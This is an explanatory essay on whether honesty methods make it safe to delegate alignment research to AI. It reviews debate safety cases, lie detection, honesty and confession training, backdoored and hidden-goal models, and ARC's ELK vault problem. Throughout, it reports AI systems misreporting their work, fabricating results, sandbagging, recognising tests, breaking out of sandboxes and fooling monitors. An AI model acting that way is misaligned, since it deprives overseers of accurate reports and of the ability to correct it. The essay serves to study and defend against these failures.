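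Finally, the AI could keep quiet about a doubt. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, imagine a research agent that gives a test a file name containing the word "scheming", which tips off the model it is testing. Emma's AI could make this mistake, notice halfway through that the 40 models might have behaved well only because they recognised the tests, and say nothing. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists a very similar failure, in which research agents acknowledge counterevidence during the analysis and then ignore it in their conclusions.

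If the AI is honest, Emma can ask it whether it left out any runs, whether it could have looked harder for problems, and what should worry her most about trusting the result. The answers take a minute and could save her weeks. Carlsmith points out that researchers judging a human colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague is trying to do good research. They have much less such evidence about an AI, and honesty research is one way to get some.

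Not every agent misreports its work. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers reviewed the agents' raw output and all the code they had committed, and were surprised to find that the agents had dropped their initial, more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Helper agents made up or misrepresented results five times, and the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem each time. These are only two case studies, but they suggest that Emma could sometimes catch a false report by having a second AI check it, provided the second AI is honest with her.

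### When can checking replace honesty?

The premise that delegation is safe "only if" the systems are honest is too strong. If an AI proves a theorem and a computer program verifies every step, it doesn't matter whether the AI is honest. Carlsmith thinks developers could even get useful research out of scheming AIs if they could check the work robustly enough and stop the AIs from doing harm in other ways. He finds the idea frightening and would accept it only as a temporary measure.

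How much people need honesty therefore depends on how well they can check the work, and Carlsmith compares kinds of research on this basis. In "number go up" work, everyone agrees on a measure and can see whether it improved. In normal science, which he thinks describes much alignment research, people have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean, but they can test their interpretation with further experiments. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or the overall argument that a system is safe, people can only think and argue, and he considers the human record there fairly weak. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using the results to build better ways of checking the conceptual work.

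Emma's report belongs to normal science. With a month and enough computers, she could check most of it by reading the logs and rerunning the experiments. But she has only an afternoon, and if AI systems produce a hundred such reports a week, nobody will check them all. Honesty is very valuable here because it lets people rely on reports that they could check in principle but don't have time to.

The argument concerns roughly human-level systems because people can still check their reports. The company could fully investigate one report in every fifty, score it on whether the AI left anything out, and use the scores to train the AI to be more honest. Behavioural methods need such scores. If the AI knew things that no investigator could discover, the company couldn't score whether it had reported them, and would face the ELK problem again. Some of Emma's problems already come close to this.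 An investigator can find a crashed run in the logs, but can't find a doubt that the AI never wrote down.

### A safety case for an AI researcher

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before trusting an AI to do research inside an AI company. It considers an AI that is slightly better than humans and could sabotage the research by faking data or writing false papers.

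In this plan, the AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question that would take a person 5 to 15 days, let it run for perhaps 12 hours, and receive something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre so that the AI can't develop a plot across projects.

The developers first train the AI through debate. One copy of the model, the "prover", breaks its conclusion into smaller claims, and another, the "estimator", gives each claim a probability. They repeat this until they reach a claim that a person could judge. A model that imitates human judges then decides which copy is right, and the training rewards the winner. A person who can't judge a whole paper may still be able to judge one small step, so the hope is that false conclusions will usually lose.

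The developer would then have to defend four claims: the AI has learned to debate about as well as it can, an AI that debates this well is nearly always correct, continued training keeps it that way during use, and the setting can tolerate the few errors that remain.

The last claim is partly arithmetic. If the AI takes $n$ actions in a project and a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them are bad, it takes $\varepsilon n$ bad actions on average. With invented numbers, if it takes 5,000 actions and 0.1% of them are bad, an average project contains five bad actions. If sabotage needs 100 bad actions, it can happen in at most one project in 20, however the AI groups its errors, since anything more frequent would push the average above five. But if one false sentence is enough to cause a disaster, five bad actions are far too many. The argument therefore works only in what Buhl and colleagues call low-stakes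 settings, where a few mistakes do little harm.

They say the argument "is not strong with current techniques". One gap is that the AI could sandbag during training by never trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. They don't know how to rule this out, and they strongly expect that doing so will take new methods for looking inside the model. They also need a mathematical proof that debaters can't win with arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. And a debate about whether each claim in a paper is true may miss a paper that misleads without containing a false statement, as a report that omits a failed run might.

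A funder who accepts all four premises of the delegation argument might still want to pay for some theory. The argument seemed to favour behavioural work over theory, but this detailed attempt to justify trusting an AI researcher needs proofs and interpretability as well as training.

### Honest but wrong

Suppose Emma's AI never noticed that its file names gave the tests away. It answers all her questions sincerely, saying that it left out no runs, did its best, and has no particular worries. The report is still wrong, and the company trains its next model with an unsafe method.

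Bowkis and colleagues develop the most serious objection to this argument. Three of the four worked on the debate safety case a year earlier. They argue that even if no AI is scheming, automated alignment research could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are catastrophically wrong, because it involves tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't safely release a dangerous AI to see what it does, so they have to measure stand-ins, such as scores on honesty tests, and judge what those scores imply about its behaviour after release.

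Human researchers make errors like this too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval teaches an AI to produce work that looks right to people, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. AI systems also make mistakes no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. These systems produce far more work than people can read carefully. Copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots.

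Papers that share a mistaken assumption can make a company greatly underestimate the risk from a model. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new model isn't scheming. Suppose Emma's company initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model isn't scheming, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results cut the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI models work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case the papers would be reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. The chance of scheming is then about 9%. Even if all ten papers were honest, a company that treated them as independent would underestimate the chance of scheming by a factor of about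 90.

Researchers in other sciences can recover from mistakes by trying again. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether", but experiments and Einstein's theory eventually persuaded physicists to give up the idea. But a company that wrongly decides a powerful AI is safe might not get another chance.

Defenders of the delegation argument can reasonably reply that they only claimed reliance is unsafe without honesty, not that honesty is enough. An honest AI also makes other people's mistakes, and some of its own, easier to find. Emma could ask the AI which assumptions its ten papers share, and it could name every one it recognised. It could also tell her how confident it was in each result, so she would know which to check first. Carlsmith would add that the AI only has to match top human experts, whose work other experts can judge fairly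 well, and that developers can start with experimental work.

The strength of this reply depends on how many of their serious errors AIs know about. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5, when given impossible coding tasks, lied about having completed them in 29% of samples. Honesty would fix errors like that. But *Beyond fabrication* also cites a test in which coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected, and that figure doesn't separate lies from honest mistakes. If training keeps rewarding research that convinces people, some models may come to believe the convincing version themselves, and making them honest wouldn't remove those errors.

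The objection lowers the value of behavioural methods, but it doesn't make foundational work on belief much more valuable. A perfect solution to ELK would reveal that Emma's AI sincerely believes the method is safe, but that belief would still be false. The objection makes research on getting AI to be right more valuable. For example, Bowkis and colleagues propose testing whether AI can combine related pieces of evidence correctly, and giving agents solved research problems whose answers the agents haven't seen.

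### Will the first AI researchers resemble today's models?

Carlsmith expects that, if timelines are fairly short, the first AIs able to do most top-level knowledge work will be "fairly similar to current models", with similar training and designs. In 2025 he thought the models of the time were quite unlikely to be schemers, so he argues that these similar AIs may not be schemers either. The similarity also supports honesty research, because a method that works on today's models is more likely to work on similar ones.

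Shah and colleagues make a related assumption, which they call continuity, that AI's general abilities won't jump suddenly when inputs such as computing power and research effort increase gradually. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, they add. So how closely the first AI researchers resemble today's models depends on how much research happens in between, and a lot could happen even in a short time. If METR's rough estimate for Anthropic is right, a year there now contains about two ordinary years of progress. Someone who expects short timelines has good reason to expect the first AI researchers to resemble today's models if they think today's methods only need more computing power, but less reason if they think AI will soon invent better methods.

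Resemblance can also be harmful, because first AI researchers that are like today's agents may also invent placeholder data and fail to report the runs they dropped. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) is much more pessimistic than Carlsmith. It describes today's agents as misaligned and warns that evaluations increasingly struggle to distinguish misaligned agents from aligned ones. Companies that hand over AI research in these conditions could start a "misalignment cycle", with misaligned agents in charge of AI development. Weak evaluations are a direct problem for behavioural methods, because developers judge those methods by what models do in tests. If a model behaves honestly only when it recognises a test, its developers can't tell whether their method worked, let alone whether it will work on the next model.

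The argument depends most on the premise that today's methods will carry over. Honest AI systems would still be useful if human researchers did more of the work than expected, or if companies checked more of it. But if the methods fail on the first AI researchers, behavioural work does little good in the scenario that was supposed to favour it. The methods have to carry over from today's models to later ones, and from facts that investigators can check, such as a crashed run, to things they can't, such as an unspoken doubt. Short timelines make the first more likely, but they are no reason to expect that a model trained to admit to crashed runs will also admit to its doubts. The translation experiment that Evans recommended is a small test of this, since honesty about German and Spanish has to carry over to French.

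## Do current honesty methods work well enough to rely on such systems?

A good score on today's tests would not be enough for Emma. Her AI's honesty has to carry over to a stronger model and to doubts she can't check, and it has to last while her company keeps training the AI to be a better researcher. As of November 2026, honesty methods could help people decide which reports to check, but there was little evidence that they could replace checking.

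### Anthropic's study of dishonest models

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) is the most direct test of honesty on uncheckable questions. It describes a hypothetical "truth serum for AIs" that would turn any model into one that says only what it believes. A company could sell the honest version, question it about the original's goals, or use it to help grade the original during training. The paper then compares several real techniques that might approximate this.

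To imitate questions that nobody can check, the researchers ruled out what they called task-specific supervision. This meant they could not train models on labelled examples of honest and dishonest answers from the situations they would test. They could train on unrelated material, to see whether the honesty would carry over.

They set up five situations in which a model lies. Two use Claude Sonnet 3.7 as Anthropic released it. In one, from a benchmark called MASK, the model plays a role that gives it a reason to lie, such as a campaign worker answering a voter's awkward question about the candidate. In the other, it answers multiple-choice questions whose answers could help a criminal. The model picks the right answer when the question is neutral, but a wrong one when, for example, the user wants to steal a neighbour's Wi-Fi password.

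For the other three situations, the researchers used models that Anthropic had trained to hide something. One does maths about as badly as a weaker Claude model unless the question contains a password. Another follows instructions written in a simple cipher, such as a request to write its whole answer as scrolling news updates, and then denies knowing of any secret instruction. The last model has a hidden goal. Its trainers first trained it on invented documents about 52 odd biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it does so.

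A false answer could be an honest mistake, so the researchers looked for evidence that each model knew the truth. A model that answers the neutral Wi-Fi question correctly knows the answer, and a model that obeys a coded instruction can read it. They were less sure about the hidden goal, because a model may not know its own goals the way it knows facts.

Ordinary fine-tuning worked best. The researchers generated about 10,000 sets of instructions that push a model towards deception, such as telling a car-advice assistant to play down dangerous faults, and trained the models on honest replies. In one kind of example, someone asks the assistant whether it has deceptive instructions, and it says yes. In another, it has just told a driver not to worry about grinding brakes, and when the driver asks whether that was honest, it admits it wasn't.

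This training raised the average share of honest answers from 27% to 52%. Adding a prompt that announced an "honest-only" mode raised it to 65%. Fine-tuning on unrelated material such as computer code and web text helped much less, so the improvement did not come simply from disrupting a fragile habit of lying.

The researchers picked situations in which the models often lie, so these percentages don't show how often Claude lies in ordinary use. For the criminal multiple-choice questions, they kept only those that the model got wrong, so its honesty started at 0% by design. The more important result is that general practice at admitting to deception made models more honest about ciphers and maths, which the practice examples didn't cover. This supports the premise that honesty can carry over to questions nobody can check. But about a third of the answers were still dishonest, and someone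 in Emma's position wouldn't know which ones.

The model with a hidden goal was the hardest to make honest. The researchers' best technique produced honesty rates near or above 80% in three of the five situations, and the password-locked model recovered 58% of its lost maths performance. The model with the hidden goal answered honestly only 10% of the time with prompting alone and 36% with fine-tuning. Its situation is the most like an audit, in which someone asks an AI what it is trying to do. Wang and colleagues don't know how high the score could go, since the model may not fully understand its own goal.

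Asking more than once helped a lot. When the researchers sampled four answers to each question with an honesty prompt, they got at least one honest answer about as often as when they asked a fine-tuned model once. If one of the four answers mentions a liking for chocolate, an auditor can ask for fifty recipes and count how many include it. Emma can't test a doubt that way. If one copy of her AI admits to a worry and three say they have none, she has something to look into, but she may have no way to find out which copy is right.

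More elaborate techniques did worse. One was steering, which adds a pattern associated with honesty to a model's internal activity. Another, adding random noise to that activity, mostly failed except on the password-locked model. The researchers also tried to give a model a separate honest personality that shared the assistant's knowledge but not its habits. The new personality still sometimes lied. These results favour the simple behavioural methods for now, though Wang and colleagues say some of the failed techniques might work with more development.

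### Can a detector find the lies?

If people can't make a model fully honest, they might at least be able to detect when it lies. Wang and colleagues scored their lie detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

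The simplest detection method was to quote the model's answers back to it in a fresh conversation and ask whether they contained anything false. This gave an average AUROC of 0.82, which rose to 0.88 with an honesty-trained version of the model and an honesty prompt. Steering scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Probes on the model's internal activity did so badly in early tests that the researchers dropped them.

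It's surprising that the simplest detector worked at all, since three of the models had been specially trained to lie or underperform. They had apparently learned to lie in one kind of conversation without learning to defend the lie in others. That is mildly good news, but the researchers had not put much effort into making the models lie consistently, which a scheming AI would have good reason to do.

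Emma can't tell from an AUROC of 0.88 alone what share of the reports a detector flags are dishonest, because that share also depends on how common lies are. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 reports her company receives contain lies, and the detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the honest reports. It flags those 8 and about 50 honest reports, so only about 14% of the flagged reports contain lies. The table shows how this share changes with other made-up figures.

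| Lies in 1,000 reports | Lies caught | Honest reports wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | about 50 (5%) | 14% |
| 10 | 8 | about 10 (1%) | 45% |
| 290 | 232 | about 36 (5%) | 87% |

When lies are rare, reducing false alarms helps much more than catching the last few lies. If a detector caught all 10 lies but still flagged 5% of honest reports, only 17% of its flags would be right. If lies were as common as GPT-5.5's were on impossible coding tasks (last row), most flags would be right.

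Even the detector whose flags are right 14% of the time would be useful. Suppose the company can fully investigate only 20 of the 1,000 reports. It should expect to find almost 3 lies if it picks from the flagged reports, compared with 0.2 if it picks at random. But the detector can't certify the reports it doesn't flag. About 940 reports would go through, and two of them would contain lies. A company could accept this if a few lies did little harm, which is the low-stakes condition that the debate safety case also needed.

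The 5% in the example is close to what Wang and colleagues found. Most of their detectors flagged around 5% of Claude's answers to ordinary questions, and some of the flagged answers did contain mistakes. They concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that many of the detectors might be just useful enough for searching old transcripts. They found lie detection harder to study than honesty training, partly because they couldn't always be sure which answers were lies.

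### Liars that researchers can verify

Suppose researchers train a model to claim that the sky is green. It might come to believe this, or it might learn to produce the words without believing anything about the sky. In either case it isn't lying, so a lie detector should not flag it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide things and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they claimed.

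Cooney and his colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute built 13 better test cases from two versions of Qwen, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. One secretly believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine word forms when it translates a sentence about the user into French, but when the user asks, it denies knowing the user's gender. Its written reasoning shows that it knows the denial is false. The versions based on the newer Qwen model also acted on their belief about gender in 78% of relevant cases outside their training.

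They tested four detectors and measured their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing would score 0.50. When a prompt told the models to lie, the three detectors that didn't read the reasoning scored between 0.81 and 0.85. On the 13 models trained to lie, the same three scored 0.65, 0.52 and 0.50.

If the detectors in Emma's example still wrongly flagged 5% of honest reports, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 would mean catching 75% of lies, or seven or eight of the ten lying reports. A balanced accuracy of 0.65 would mean catching 35%, or three or four reports, and 0.52 would mean catching 9%, or about one.

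The fourth detector, GPT-5.5 Pro reading the model's reasoning, did much better, at 0.82. But its job was easier because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They had little choice, because proving that a model secretly believes something already means detecting the lie in some way. So experiments like this can't cover lies that leave no trace, such as Emma's AI keeping quiet about a doubt that never appears in its reasoning.

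Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weaker hope, which they find plausible, is that a detector can be one of many tools auditors use to look for trouble. The stronger hope is that it could justify claims such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has that goal", which they conclude current detectors can't do. A detector that meets the weaker hope would be enough for some delegation, such as sorting reports that people could check if they had time. For reports that nobody can check, Emma needs one that meets the stronger hope.

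### Asking a model about itself

An auditor might ask an AI how it would behave, for example whether it would lie under pressure. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such answers with what models did in nine tests of behaviour. The correlation between the models' predictions and their behaviour was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Showing a model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, and asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. The models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, with no special knowledge of themselves. The most advanced models showed no clear advantage.

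This doesn't show that the models were lying, because an AI that doesn't know how it behaves can answer an auditor sincerely and still be wrong. However, *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which language models had some privileged access to facts about themselves. It also describes a method in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions then admitted to hidden goals too. A model might know about a goal it has learned and still be bad at predicting how often it will do something.

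Fortunately, Emma's question is mostly easier, because she wants to know whether her AI left out one of the 40 models, not how often it tends to leave things out, and the AI has the project's history in front of it. OpenAI has worked on this kind of honesty. In late 2025, its researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to make "confessions", separate reports on its own conduct. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that most of the training was normal, but in a quarter of it the model did a task and then reported whether it had followed OpenAI's safety policy. The tests included some designed to provoke scheming and cheating, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*.

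The confession earns a reward only for honesty, and a bad confession doesn't reduce the reward for the task. So a model that cheats on a coding test can keep the points it got by cheating and earn more by admitting it. Four of the OpenAI researchers, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" that pays people to turn themselves in and lets them keep what they stole. They hypothesize that this will teach models to be as honest as possible in confessions.

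*Split Personality Training* reports that OpenAI's confessions method has low false-negative rates, meaning that the models seldom misbehaved without confessing. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* notes that the experiments were fairly small and the confessions sometimes inaccurate. The method doesn't stop a model from misbehaving, but Emma would mainly want to know what had gone wrong, which she could learn from a confession.

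Confession training supports the delegation argument better than most results, because it targets the model's account of its own work. But a grader can score a confession about cheating on a coding test, not one about a doubt the model never expressed. A model might learn to confess everything or only what a grader could find out, and training on gradable tasks wouldn't tell us which.

The tip line could also become less attractive if developers used confessions to find out where models misbehave and adjusted the training to stop it. Confessing would then have a downside, at least for a model that wanted to keep misbehaving and understood how developers used its answers. Today's models may not think that far ahead, but Emma's could.

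### Would the honesty last?

Wang and colleagues always did honesty training last, after all other training. This was a sensible way to compare techniques, but they didn't test what happens when a company keeps training the model afterwards. Emma's company would probably go on rewarding its AI for solving research problems, and some of those rewards might favour reports that look better than they should.

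Honesty training might make a model worse at its job if it changes the weights the model uses for that job. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by putting the honest personality in a small add-on to the network, which the researchers switch off while the model does its normal work. A company could also keep training the main model without changing the add-on, though it would have to check that the add-on still worked on the updated model.

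Some developers might want to use a lie detector in training, penalising any answer that it flags. This is risky because a model can avoid the penalty by learning to lie in ways the detector misses instead of lying less, and the detector's score would look equally good in both cases. A technique would have to withstand this pressure before a company could use it this way. Wang and colleagues did not study whether theirs could and weren't sure it would be practical. Cooney and colleagues also didn't train any model against their detectors, and see that as an important next step.

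There is currently very little evidence for or against the delegation argument's assumption that honesty lasts. This gap is easier to fill than the others because researchers don't need a theory of belief to do it. They could take an honesty-trained model, train it further on difficult research tasks, and test its honesty again. A result within a year would still be useful on most short timelines.

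### Are stronger models more honest?

Cooney and colleagues tested their four detectors on 31 models, from small ones to some with about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and all four worked better on the more capable models. But they showed this only for lies that a prompt had asked for. The 13 models trained to lie were all of similar size, so it is unclear whether the trend holds for them.

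Recent Claude models also do well on tests of honesty under pressure. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's results, Claude Mythos Preview was honest 95.4% of the time on MASK, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview also rejected false assumptions in users' questions 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 made things up and flattered users much less than Sonnet 4.6 did, though it was less well aligned overall than the company's more capable models.

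These results are some evidence that ordinary training makes models more honest as they improve. But Wang and colleagues included MASK because they expected its lies to be easy to detect, and it has little in common with the hidden goal that gave them the most trouble. A score of 95% on MASK is little evidence about whether Emma's AI would admit to a doubt.

The tests are also becoming less reliable. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 after testing it in more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which it could solve only by breaking out of a deliberately weak sandbox (an enclosed computer environment). It used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also suspected that it was in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict (Help Net Security,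 *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Opus 5.5 had a similar rate of 3.3% and voiced such suspicions less often.

This was a test of obedience, but the same problem affects tests of honesty. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's safety report on an earlier model, raises another problem. Many of the AI systems that judged the model came from the same family, so their agreement might reflect shared assumptions. Wang and colleagues also used Claude models as judges, but they told the judges what the tested model was hiding, which reduces that risk.

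Honest models can also misjudge their own work. According to Anthropic's account of Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the model tends to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing research. Emma would want to know this before reading a report that calls a method a breakthrough.

By Anthropic's assessment, the systems that would take over research do not exist yet. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as far from able to replace the company's researchers. Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain how its models would behave.

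### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authority and on "how it communicates back to the user" about its work.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose the actions it had taken. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The press reports don't name these evaluations or give the scores, so outsiders can't tell how large the decline was.

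GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, but it explained less reliably what it had done. This is a problem for the delegation argument, because companies will want to hand research to the model that does it best, and on this evidence they can't assume that the same model will also describe its work most honestly. The reports don't mention whether OpenAI had used confession training on GPT-6.1 Astra, so the episode is not a test of that method.

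People who favour delegation can point out that the tests worked, since OpenAI found the problem before release and gave up a planned product because of it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the cause, and use training that rewards the right behaviour. It evidently thinks further training can fix the fault.

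But people can find and train against this kind of fault, because testers can compare a model's account of its actions with a record of what it did. They would have no such record to check whether a model had left a doubt unstated.

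## Why would long timelines favour foundational work on belief and elicitation?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows when people have no record to check its answers against, or couldn't understand one. Nobody knows whether a general solution exists, and the best-known attempts to find one were theoretical, so the benefits may be years away.

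### The vault

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond, a camera and complicated security machinery. The owner can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI does it instead.

The core of the AI is a predictor, a network that takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Fiona rates some of the predicted videos, and her developers train a model to imitate her ratings. The AI then searches through many plans and carries out one whose predicted video would get a high rating.

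Some of these plans keep the diamond safe. Others let a thief swap it for a fake, or put a screen in front of the camera that shows a diamond. Fiona would rate all these videos highly because they look the same, so her ratings give the AI no reason to prefer a plan that protects the diamond to one that fools her. She could install more cameras, but a clever enough plan might fool them all, and she would have to keep improving them as the AI found new ways around them.

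The predictor must have taken the screen into account to predict the picture, so Fiona could try asking it. Her developers add a reporter, a second output that answers questions in English and can draw on the predictor's internal computation. For each plan, Fiona asks, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and rejects the plan if the answer is no, without needing to understand how the theft would work.

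The developers can train the reporter only on scenes where Fiona is sure of the answer. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious, and reward the reporter for agreeing with Fiona. They hope the reporter will also answer honestly about plans she can't understand.

This training could produce either of two reporters. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the diamond into English. The "human simulator" uses the predicted video to infer what Fiona would conclude from it.

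| Scene | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | "Yes, it's there" | "Yes, it's there" |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | Yes | "No, it's gone" | "No, it's gone" |
| A thief hides the theft behind a screen | No | "No, it's gone" | "Yes, it's there" |

The direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score in training if Fiona labels every scene correctly, and they differ only when she most needs the right answer. If she mislabels even one training scene, the human simulator copies her mistake and scores better than the direct translator.

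### Why don't more labels help?

ARC looked for a solution through a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way of training the reporter. The breaker describes a way the predictor might work inside, and a bad reporter that the training could then produce. The breaker's case only has to be possible, because ARC wants a solution that works even in the worst case. If the builder can't show that the case is implausible, the proposal fails and the builder tries another. Researchers can test many proposals this way in the time it would take to run one experiment.

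A natural next proposal is to improve the labels. Suppose Fiona's trusted colleague George runs the vault and tries to fool her, then labels the scenes himself, since he knows what he did. The camera's software has a hundred faults that a person could find. George thinks of faults 7, 9 and 42, and exploits fault 9. Fiona checks for faults 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates Fiona would now give wrong answers in training.

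The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all hundred faults, and so works out everything that people like Fiona and George could from the video. It does as well as the direct translator on George's scenes, but it still fails when the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder could then use AI assistants to teach George the new physics, so that he can invent harder scenes. Even if these assistants are honest, as ARC assumed for the sake of argument, the breaker can describe a reporter that concludes whatever the best-taught humans would conclude. To defeat it, people would have to learn everything the predictor knows, and science may not teach them that much with a similar amount of computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold might take much less computation than training one that can explain the folding. ARC wants a solution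 that needs only a little more computation than ordinary training, so it can't assume that people will learn everything the predictor knows.

In a third proposal, people adopt the best model of the world that training can find with the same amount of compute, and use it to label scenes. The breaker points out that this model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief". Christiano and colleagues call the problem of matching an AI's concepts to human ones "ontology identification".

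Labels fail each time because they record what some people concluded with some amount of help, so a reporter can always match them by imitating what those people would conclude with the same help.

ARC therefore also tried to change what training rewards. For example, developers could penalise reporters that do a lot of computation, because the human simulator has to work through the whole scene as a person would, while the direct translator might just look up an answer that the predictor already has. The breaker imagines a predictor so large that looking up the answer takes more computation than imitating a person. ARC still thought this approach was much more promising than the others, since cleverly chosen training scenes might ensure that the honest answer takes less computation.

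Another proposal was to favour reporters that answer early, before the predictor has worked out the final video. An honest reporter can answer "stolen" as soon as the predictor has worked out that the theft happens, while a human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out what Fiona will be shown. But suppose a careful thief tampers with the camera first, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. It is then settled that Fiona will think the diamond is safe, but not whether he will steal it. A reporter that answers as soon as either is settled would answer "safe" before an honest reporter could answer.

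ARC found a counterexample to each of its proposals. Christiano and colleagues were still optimistic, because several of the proposals beat the simplest version of the human simulator and no counterexample clearly captured a fundamental difficulty.

### What does the predictor know?

The story depends on the claim that the predictor "knows" about the screen. Philosophers often explain belief by its function. On this view, someone believes it is raining if they are in a state that normally depends on whether it is raining and leads them to do things like take an umbrella. We could look for a state with this kind of function in a neural network.

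ARC has no formal definition of knowledge, but Christiano and colleagues listed signs that together strongly suggest an AI knows an answer: the question is about something plain in the outside world, and the right and wrong answers are very different; the AI understands the words well enough to predict how people would use them; and some feature of its internal computation reliably tracks the fact and improves its performance.

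The last sign matters because a large network contains many features that track a given fact by coincidence. Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 200 scenes and finds a feature that is active whenever the diamond is missing. The feature may be tracking the alarm, which went off in every theft. If so, when a thief disables the alarm, the probe will wrongly indicate that the diamond is safe. The researcher needs to check that the feature still tracks the diamond in new scenes, and that removing it makes the predictor less accurate.

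ARC decided not to define knowledge until it had a proposal whose failures were debatable, since every proposal so far failed in clear cases. One reader of ARC's announcement thought this would cause trouble because what counts as "the same diamond" depends on the details of how people think about diamonds, so an AI can't find the answer just by observing the world. Christiano replied that in many cases there is no ambiguity about whether the diamond stayed in the room, even if no human could find out.

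Christiano's reply works for diamonds, but many of the things people will want to ask an AI are less clear. Emma, for example, wants to know what should worry her most about her AI's report. ARC's version of ELK covers only straightforward questions, such as whether the AI knew that its file names gave the tests away. If the AI had a doubt that never affected its work, that doubt wouldn't clearly count as knowledge by ARC's signs. So even a complete solution to ELK might not tell Emma everything she wants to know, and there would be more work left for a theory of belief.

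### The argument from time

Long timelines would favour foundational work on belief and elicitation because its steps have to happen in order, its benefits come late, and people need it most once AI systems know things that humans can't check.

Suppose it takes three years to define belief, three more to design a way to extract beliefs, and another three to make it work on the largest models. Researchers who start now would finish near the end of 2035. That is just in time if AI takes over all AI research then, but eight years late if it does so at the end of 2027.

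An unfinished solution may also be worth little. If a training method gives Fiona an honest reporter for most predictors, but nobody can tell which ones, she still can't rely on the reporter's "yes".

AI systems whose answers people can't check will presumably arrive on any timeline. Long timelines give people more time to solve the problem before then, though they don't make it more important. On short timelines, people have to hope that roughly human-level systems will help them solve it, which brings back the delegation argument.

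ARC had another reason to start early. Christiano and colleagues feared that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon after AI passed that level, especially if progress was fast. They also expected that good experiments on ELK might become possible only shortly before people needed the answer, because models at the time were too weak to know much that humans didn't.

### ARC's odds and what came next

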